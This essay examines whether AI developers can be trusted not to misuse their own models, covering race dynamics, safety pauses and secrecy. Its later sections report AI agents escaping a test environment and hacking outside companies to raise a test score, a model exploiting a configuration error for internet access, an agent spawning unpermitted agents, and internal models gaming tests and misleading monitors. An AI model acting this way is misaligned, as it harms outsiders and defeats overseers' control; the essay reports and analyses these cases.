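Amodei's reply to Calvin suggests the opposite, because it mostly lists things that cost Anthropic money. The company's filters against biological weapons block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise that their own filters are looser. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, even through other countries. In the interview Angelo reported, Amodei also said that warning about risks is not in the company's commercial interest.

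These two lines of defence are in tension. If restraint is profitable, a selfish company would practise it too, so the public hardly needs to rely on anybody's values. If restraint loses money, practising it is some evidence of good values, but the market will favour rivals who don't. Restraint is probably profitable in some cases and not in others. A business customer can compare data protection terms before signing, but outsiders can't reward a chief executive for turning down an improper internal project they never hear about. Restraint at least need not be ruinous. Amodei notes that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year when the company was openly disagreeing with government policy.

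A damaged reputation may also harm a developer less than the argument assumes. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the signatories, who include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win people's trust while retreating from earlier commitments. The next day Anthropic began trading at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Investors had little time to take in the statement and may have heard the charges before, so this shows only that a public accusation from eminent people did not stop the sale. Buyers can sell their shares but, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains, they have no voice in how the company is run.

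### What Amodei concedes

Amodei, the best-known advocate of the careful developer, does not think that good values are enough. In his January essay he ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize or abuse power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is "somewhat awkward" for him. They control data centres and frontier models, know best how to use them, and in some cases are in daily contact with hundreds of millions of people, whom they could in his view "brainwash". But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what an AI-powered autocracy requires would be illegal, or at least very suspicious, for them to do.

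Ordinary corporate governance, he continues, exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, and is unlikely to be up to governing AI companies. He suggests that there may be value in companies publicly committing not to do certain things, perhaps as part of their corporate governance:

- privately build or stockpile military hardware;
- let single individuals use large amounts of computing power in unaccountable ways;
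- use their AI products as propaganda to turn public opinion in their favour.

The most interesting of these commitments, on computing power, addresses the case where the head of a company has a huge AI workforce that follows orders without objection. It would apply before that person had done anything else wrong. The other two deal with force and covert influence. None of the three mentions reading customers' confidential data or misleading regulators, the misuses that today's models already make easy.

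Amodei goes further in the June essay, writing that AI will soon be so capable that he worries "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century as cases in which companies captured the state or came to resemble one. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protections against political favouritism, and AI companies to have more separation of powers than private firms usually have. He gives Anthropic's trust as one example of such a structure and says the industry should look for stronger ones. Yet the compulsory tests he proposes cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and would not directly address misuse by the developer.

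Frazier notes that Amodei has a large financial stake in AI policy. That is a reason to check whether his proposals favor Anthropic, but it also makes these admissions more believable, because a chief executive gains little by telling the public to be wary of companies like his own.

### Three claims inside "trust our values"

Someone who says that a developer's values make misuse unlikely may mean that its leaders sincerely hold those values, that the values will survive pressure and a change of leadership, or that they govern what the organisation does. Each claim needs its own evidence. A company's leaders could be sincere even if their values would not last and do not govern what the company does.

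Developers' sincerity is the easiest part of the argument to support. The best evidence is conduct that went against the company's interests and that a cynical company would not have chosen. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on military use of its models, which according to Dubach led to a contracting dispute with the US government and a court case. Amodei says this stance could have seriously damaged the company's future. Of everything on his list, it bears most directly on misuse by controllers, because Anthropic was restraining a government. Refusing Chinese customers is weaker evidence, because a company that only wanted favour in Washington might do the same. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth suggests that money is not their main motive, but people can be indifferent to money and still want power. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic,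 accepts that it has made substantial sacrifices and sees no nefarious schemes, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases.

To support the claim that its values will last, a company would need a record of keeping its commitments through a bad year and under a new chief executive. Anthropic can't yet show the second, because all seven founders are still there, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company they own has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The filing also warns that competition, the departure of senior people or rapid growth could pull Anthropic away from its mission. OpenAI's history is not encouraging either. Most of its founders have left, and Amodei quit after disagreements over its direction and approach to safety. Anthropic exists partly because people who had worked at OpenAI were no longer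 willing to rely on its leadership. Altman reserves the right to change OpenAI's principles, and his promise to be open about when, how and why would not prevent a change, though it would let outsiders see it.

The claim that values govern the organisation is the hardest to check from outside. Good evidence would include records of who used the strongest models and for what, and cases where a rule stopped somebody senior. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself" among its goals, but a stated goal does not show what happens in practice. One item on Calvin's list shows how an organisation can act in ways its leader will not defend. Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked this back. Amodei agreed that the company could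 have handled the matter better. If a letter to Congress can go wrong like this, so can a middle manager's use of an internal model, which far fewer people will read about.

Most of the public debate about Anthropic concerns sincerity. The other two claims matter more for misuse by the people who control AI, as Forethought's fictional example of Dr Reeves illustrates.

### Every developer can think it is the responsible one

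Suppose each of the five best-resourced developers is convinced that it is the most responsible. At least four are wrong, so a company whose only evidence is its own conviction should put its chance of being right at no more than about one in five. Yet all five conclude that they must stay ahead, and in trying to do so they sustain the race that each gives as its reason for taking part.

Developers can also use this belief to excuse a great deal. Calvin's complaints included $500 billion of deals for computing power and a team to design Anthropic's own chips. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business, and that a good fraction of what Calvin criticised follows from the company's long-standing strategy. His answer is consistent, but a strategy that requires being at the frontier can justify almost any expansion. To make the bet testable, a company would have to say in advance what would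 persuade it that the bet had failed. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a personal essay by the OpenAI and Harvard researcher Boaz Barak, warns that fear of AI's risks encourages the idea that the "good guys must win" and that the end justifies the means. Barak attributes America's success over 250 years to checks and balances, not to all its presidents having been saints or geniuses.

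The best reply is that the fifth company may be right about itself even if the other four are wrong. Developers differ, sometimes visibly. Amodei, for example, points to some companies' negligence over models that sexualise children. If the most careful company gave up because any company could make the same claim, the less careful ones would carry on, and the public would be worse off.

I find nothing wrong with this reply, but it is incomplete. Someone outside the company has to make the comparison, using evidence that a careless company could not easily fake.

 

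The "better us than them" argument is also only a reason to build. It doesn't justify leaving the winner unwatched, because a developer can be at the frontier with inspectors on site. Anthropic seems to accept part of this. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

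## Does competition weaken safeguards?

A developer that will slow down only if its rivals do is in a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer that everyone take care, but each does better by taking slightly less care than the others. The strength of this incentive depends on how far ahead a company is, how much it minds losing and how much time its safeguards take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this problem.

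### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its progress is *c* − *s*. The team with the most progress builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

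Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the strongest team leads the second by Δ. The leader would like to take full precautions. But if the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is the chance that its hastier AI works. If it stays behind instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), since the leader's AI works with probability *s* and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*. Overtaking pays when

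*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

If the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*, the second team will cut its own precautions to get in front, and the leader has to cut in reply. This continues until the leader's safety falls to Δ/*e*. At that point the second team gains nothing by overtaking, and the leader would only endanger itself by going lower, since it is already winning. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader ends up at *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

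Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a lead of 0.2 is worth as much as cutting precautions from 1 to 0.8. If enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The second team could win by dropping its safety to 0.3, but it has no reason to, because it already expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from staying behind. If enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%, because both teams mind losing twice as much, although neither has become less competent. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.4, the leader would take full precautions, eliminating the risk.

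### More teams and more information

The full model doesn't fix the lead in advance. It draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A large µ means that skill decides the race and haste adds little. With µ = 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Whose capability the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
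|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row of the table. When the teams know everything, this is because the top two of five are usually closer together than two teams on their own. The average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. When the teams know nothing, each team in a larger field has less reason to be careful, because it is less likely to win and its own recklessness can hurt it only if it wins. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first.

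More surprisingly, the race is safer when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 then take full precautions. If they know both capabilities, the risk is 42%, because a team with a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. The risk can be even higher when each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team will take heavy risks even when its rival is weaker. But with µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when they know both.

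These findings concern what developers know about capability. Most proposals for slowing down together depend on companies being able to check one another's precautions, which the model does not cover. It also does not show how many developers there should be, because having more could worsen the race but leave each one less powerful.

### From accidents to misuse

The disaster in the race model is an accident that harms everyone, including the team that causes it. The model applies to misuse by the people who control AI only if safeguards against such misuse slow a company down, weakening the safeguards makes misuse more likely, and those people count their own misuse as a loss.

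Weaker safeguards probably make misuse more likely, but many safeguards slow research less than the race model assumes. In that model, each unit of safety reduces progress by a full unit. A log of which employees used an internal model, and for what, takes almost no research time, and a rule that two managers must approve unusual requests might delay work by a few hours. Training an AI workforce to weigh the ethics of every order would take more time.

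The people in charge are very unlikely to see misuse as a loss. An accident with a dangerous model is bad for a chief executive, but reading a competitor's contracts could be quite useful. Suppose the winner gains something from misuse, so that it gets 0.1 instead of 0 when its safeguards fail, while everyone else still gets 0. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the second team now compares 0.9*s* − 0.08 from overtaking with 0.6*s* from staying behind. The leader's safeguards settle at about 0.27 instead of 0.5, and the chance that they fail rises from 50% to 73%. If misuse were worth as much to the people in charge as honest success, they would have no reason to keep safeguards, with or without a competitor.

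In the race model, a big lead reduces the risk of accidents, because a leader with no close rival has time to take every precaution. But the lead is also what makes misuse by those who control the AI dangerous, because a company that is a year ahead has a year in which nobody could counter what it did with its system. Slowing the race would therefore help more against accidents than against misuse.

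### Competition that rewards care

The race model leaves out reputation, so a careful team loses progress and gains only a lower chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that real companies gain much more from being careful, and explains how his "race to the top" is supposed to work. Many of Anthropic's hires joined because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down what it was. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

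One way to add this to the race model is to suppose that better recruits and loyal customers restore a fraction *r* of the progress lost to precautions. Progress is then *c* − (1 − *r*)*s*. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety below the leader's by Δ/(1 − *r*) instead of Δ, and the leader's safety becomes min(1, Δ/(*e*(1 − *r*))). If half of the lost progress is restored, a leader with a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.4 takes full precautions, and the risk falls from 50% to zero. With an enmity of 0.8, the risk falls only from 75% to 50%, so even a strong reward for care may not offset high enmity.

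The best recent example of an AI company matching a rival's safeguard concerns outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let a team of them work inside the company with access like an employee's. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei reports that by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. OpenAI made its promise without a law requiring it, as Amodei's theory predicts. But evaluators barely slow a training run, so this is little evidence of whether rivals would match a safeguard that delayed them by months.

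Recruits and customers also can't see whether a company's executives obey a rule against misusing its own models, so announcing such a rule could earn the company more credit than enforcing it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause on its own seems to fit the race model. If a company with a small lead promises to take full precautions whatever its competitors do, it can't keep that promise without losing the race. Anthropic's chief science officer cited competitors' speed as a reason for dropping the pledge.

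In a June statement quoted by Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation that is needed. It said a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic added that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead.

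One difficulty with this explanation is that, by Amodei's own account, Anthropic was several months ahead when it dropped the pledge in early 2026. In the race model, a company is best able to take precautions when it is ahead. Anthropic might answer that the pledge also bound it in later years, when it might have lost its lead. But a company that simply wanted to grow faster would give the same reason, and the decision alone doesn't show which motive Anthropic had.

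Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is sensible for misuse by customers, because a criminal refused by one company's chatbot can use one with weaker safeguards, so the refusal may protect nobody.

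This reasoning doesn't apply to misuse by controllers. If a rival's executives read their customers' files, OpenAI's ban on doing so still protects OpenAI's customers just as well. A company could argue that it needs the same advantage as its rival, but not that its own safeguard had become pointless.

Small running costs can also lead companies to weaken their safeguards. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are classifiers, smaller models that screen conversations. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that for some models they add close to 5% to the cost of inference, the computing a model needs to produce its answers. He worries about a prisoner's dilemma in which companies remove their classifiers to save money. If inference took up half of a company's revenue, removing them would add 2.5 percentage points to its profit margin. A company that cares about biological weapons can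 easily afford to keep them, but the temptation to save the money returns every quarter, and a rival under financial strain may be less willing to keep paying.

Amodei was warning about what companies may do. He didn't report that any company had removed its classifiers for this reason, but he noted that some had never installed them.

### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their own work despite competition. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Soon afterwards OpenAI found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

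OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to test whether the safeguards worked. It also moved research to more isolated computer systems, at what it called "great cost and delays".

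OpenAI also widened its monitoring without waiting for a common rule. Before the incident, it had focused on internal coding agents and the largest training runs, leaving out some work in which models used tools. It now estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. That is a far bigger share than Anthropic's classifiers take, and much of the monitoring covers research, where a shortage of computing directly slows work on the next model.

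OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning four days after its main rival, Anthropic, said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The pause is the best evidence against the claim that no lab can move first. Altman wrote in a post that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

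At the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after Claude took unauthorised actions during security tests. The company also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly suspended its own, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). Because Anthropic announced the pause only afterwards, it could not have reassured rivals at the time that they could safely slow down.

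OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. During the pause, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

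These pauses show that a company can hold back alone for weeks, even when doing so hurts it. They are consistent with the race model, in which a leader also uses its lead to take precautions, because a few weeks is a small part of a lead of several months. A company that held back until a rival overtook it would contradict the model, but neither company has reported doing so. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour.

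Freedman also thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including the head of safety systems. The threat of resignations works against commercial pressure, much as Amodei's theory about recruits suggests. However, this threat is effective only until AI does most of the researchers' work.

There are two further reasons for caution about misuse by controllers. First, accidents and worrying test results prompted these pauses, and the July accident had victims outside the company. An executive who quietly used a model to study a competitor would cause neither an accident nor a worrying test result. Second, OpenAI's new monitoring looks for unauthorised access and data theft, so it might catch an employee who used an AI agent to steal files, but the alerts go to OpenAI's own teams.

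A delayed release also leaves the developer with access to the model. After Amodei called for a slowdown, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India. That would widen the gap between what companies can do and what everyone else can, as Anthropic's delay with Mythos did. In a reply to Axios, summarised by Inc. Russia, Anthropic pointed out that withholding a model from release doesn't make it safe, because internal use carries risks too. A pause in training, by contrast, also delays the developer's own access to a stronger model.

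### Can one company hold back alone?

By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the signatories say "intense competitive pressure" prevents any single lab from slowing by itself. They know that pressure first-hand, but they also have an interest in this explanation, because it can justify working at a company whose pace they think is dangerous.

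In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan with three steps:

1. Each company admits permanent outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because the law makes certain kinds of coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that the others comply.

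Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face incident. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

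Anthropic takes only the first step alone, and that step barely slows it down. A company that believed the race model would do the same. The plan is therefore good evidence that Amodei thinks one company can't slow down very much alone, but weaker evidence that he is right. In the meantime, he wants companies to set standards voluntarily because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, which limits how much even a coordinated group could slow down.

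In the first reactions to the proposal, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support, while President Trump said no and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Rival executives could easily endorse a common slowdown because nothing in it bound them until others joined. Governments have since taken small steps. Besides the White House accord, Amodei mentions a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

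OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he does not mean that greatly speeding up this research is the right thing for the research community to do collectively. He says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he wants companies' own frameworks to become safety requirements that bind everyone, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

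In a later essay, Pachocki proposed basing such limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A lower score means better predictions. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. Altman backed the idea.

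OpenAI published its scores on a fixed sample of company code to start a discussion. The logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began regularly solving open problems in mathematics at around 0.76. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes Pachocki admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

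In the race model, that disclosure could raise or lower the risk. If companies previously knew only their own strength, the table above suggests that telling everyone would lower the risk between moderate rivals and leave it unchanged between bitter ones, though it could raise the risk between bitter rivals where skill matters more than haste. Publishing the numbers is also a small sacrifice that OpenAI made alone, although the limit itself would need the other companies to take part.

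The measure has serious problems. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says that different labs' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure but points out that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores because OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through later stages of training. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make rapid progress through those later stages.

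An effective limit on capability would reduce the risks from concentrated capability as well as from accidents, since a company can't misuse a model it hasn't built. But it wouldn't prevent executives from misusing models below the limit, including today's. Most safeguards against that kind of misuse don't require rivals to reach an agreement.

The Center for AI Safety's November statement against Anthropic blames the company rather than the AI race. The pledge Anthropic dropped in February is the clearest example of the retreat the signatories criticize. If competition had left the company no choice, the criticism would be somewhat unfair to its leaders, but then nobody should rely on a similar pledge from any other company under the same pressure. If the leaders did have a choice, competition is less of an excuse.

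In an essay from the same month, Amodei gives Anthropic's side of the argument. He concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but he stands by the strategy. He considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

That last promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so outsiders could hardly ever show that the company had broken it. The pauses of 2026 suggest that the company could have promised something firmer. If it had replaced its old pledge in February with a commitment to stop training the models concerned for two weeks after any serious break-in by one of them, its conduct that summer might well have met the terms.

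## What secrecy hides, and the reasons given for it

Most of what the public knows about the pauses and break-ins of 2026 comes from the companies' own statements. A developer that doesn't release a model also keeps most of the evidence about how its staff use it. Some of its reasons for doing so are good, and a developer with nothing to hide could act on them too.

### Why a developer may keep its best model to itself

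Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that the fees a company earns by selling access to its best model may soon look small compared with what it could gain by using the model for its own research. They imagine a developer going from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. A chip that is answering a customer's question isn't running an experiment, so customers would have to pay a great deal to compete with research for the company's chips.

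Selling a model also lets competitors use it. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 because OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's programming tools before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. OpenAI replied that its use was normal in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic still allowed access for evaluation and safety work. A company can block a rival it recognises and keep selling to everyone else. A rival that uses other people's accounts is harder to stop, and the only complete protection is not to release the model.

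Stix and colleagues also describe a market in which the leader takes most of the business. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while each answer cost a few cents, so the company with the best model could serve a large part of the world cheaply. Such a market gives a company a reason to release its model, because it wins customers by selling to them, unless withholding the model could gain it something worth more than today's customers. Stix and colleagues suggest this could be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans. If the first company to build AGI gained a lead that nobody could close, it would make sense to keep rivals away from the models leading up to it. Nobody knows whether such a lead would last, though leads so far have lasted months.

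Known delays before release vary. The usual historical example is GPT-4, which OpenAI held for six months. OpenAI held Voice Engine, a model that imitates voices, for more than a year, and Stix and colleagues commend this because the company apparently used the time for safety research. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the public typically heard about a new capability three to nine months after it first existed.

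In 2026 OpenAI announced that it was delaying its Astra model. The delay was under way by 10 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI's staff may have been using the model for much longer than the announced delay.

Anthropic has a model, "Model 2", that it doesn't plan to release. The model is somewhat stronger than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

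How much the public is missing depends on the measure. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document in which Anthropic revealed Model 2, puts the model only about a month of normal progress ahead on a general index of capability. But on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. This pattern is consistent with a company wanting to speed up its research in private, but also with one that had tuned a model for internal jobs and saw no market for it.

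### When safety is the reason for keeping a model inside

In November 2026 Axios reported on a debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen people familiar with it. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to go on training new ones at all. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the safety problems could be fixed.

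They worry that because reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, a very capable model may learn to cheat on the tests or get around its restrictions. They also worry that the most advanced internal models increasingly conceal their reasoning and sometimes give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a compromise in which the companies would offer the strongest models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

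OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold releases back even at a commercial cost, and it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to strengthen security.

These employees mostly fear what the models might do on their own. Keeping the models internal is the worst of the options if the concern is misuse by the people who control them. The same is true of any model that a developer withholds but keeps using. Selling through narrow applications would also leave the full model with the developer.

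The account rests on anonymous sources, so it is hard to tell how many employees hold each view. Outsiders can't judge the danger because the characteristics of unreleased models are secret, as Inc. Russia points out. When a company says a model is too dangerous to release, the public can't tell how much the danger influenced the decision and how much the commercial advantage did.

### What outsiders cannot see

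Fear of punishment restrains people only if there is a decent chance that somebody will notice the harm, trace it to the company and prove what the person responsible was trying to do. Secrecy can lower all three chances. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. Then one misuse in eight is punished, and a person who weighs only the gain, the penalty and the odds will go ahead unless the penalty is more than eight times the gain. If outsiders could always trace the harm, one misuse in four would be punished, and a penalty of a little over four times the gain would be enough to deter that person.

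Tracing an attack is difficult when outsiders don't know which models exist. After the July attack on its systems, Hugging Face considered two possibilities in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026): somebody had tricked a commercial model into helping, or the attacker was running an openly available model without restrictions. In fact the attackers were OpenAI's own models, including a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of their actions, but outsiders can't use a log to identify a model they have never heard of. People are also easier to deceive when they don't know what models can do. METR gives the example of faked photographs, which people can distrust appropriately only if they know that a model can produce them.

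Outsiders also don't know who is allowed to use the models. This matters because colleagues are often the only witnesses to misuse. If 500 employees use a model and can see one another's work, an odd request may attract attention, but if only five do, it may not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. That is a sensible precaution, but Anthropic doesn't say how many such accounts remain.

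A company may not monitor all of its own internal AI use. Anthropic admits, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that its after-the-fact monitoring doesn't yet cover all employees or all use of computing clusters with very sensitive resources. One employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task in such a cluster. Old instructions led it to start more agents, which could act without asking permission. The company noticed only because the agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. Someone quietly copying files would not have drawn attention that way.

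Secrecy can also hide which refusals a developer has removed. Anthropic explains that it offers one recent model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in risky areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 goes to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. The public knows that both versions exist. If it knew only about Fable 5, independent tests of that version would lead people to underestimate what the developer's staff could do.

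The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its filters against biological weapons. The traffic came from roughly 50,000 people and was labeled as internal use, which switched the filters off. Anthropic thinks the risk was low, and worries more about similar mistakes that it hasn't found. This was an error, but exempting internal use from the filters assumes that insiders don't need them, and an insider who wanted to misuse the model would benefit from that assumption.

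The purpose of a request is harder to observe than the request itself. Kokotajlo lists some requests that people inside a leading company might make of its best AI. The legal team wants help defeating lawsuits, the security team wants to find out which employees are leaking, the communications team wants to beat the company's critics, and everyone with access asks for advice on office politics. Some of this is ordinary work. The same model could help the legal team prepare an honest defence or work out which documents a court will never ask for. When Anthropic described the internal use of Mythos Preview in spring 2026, its categories were coding, data generation and "other agentic use cases", the last of which could include almost anything.

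Finally, customers can't see whether the developer has used its models to read their data for its own purposes. A contract can forbid this, but reading a file doesn't damage or remove it, so a breach may leave no trace on the customer's side. The customer may become suspicious only when the developer releases something similar, and the developer can then say, truthfully or not, that it had the same idea independently.

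### A denial that is hard to check

A dispute of this kind arose in September 2026. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

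Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, 2026). Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying. He thinks it's more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

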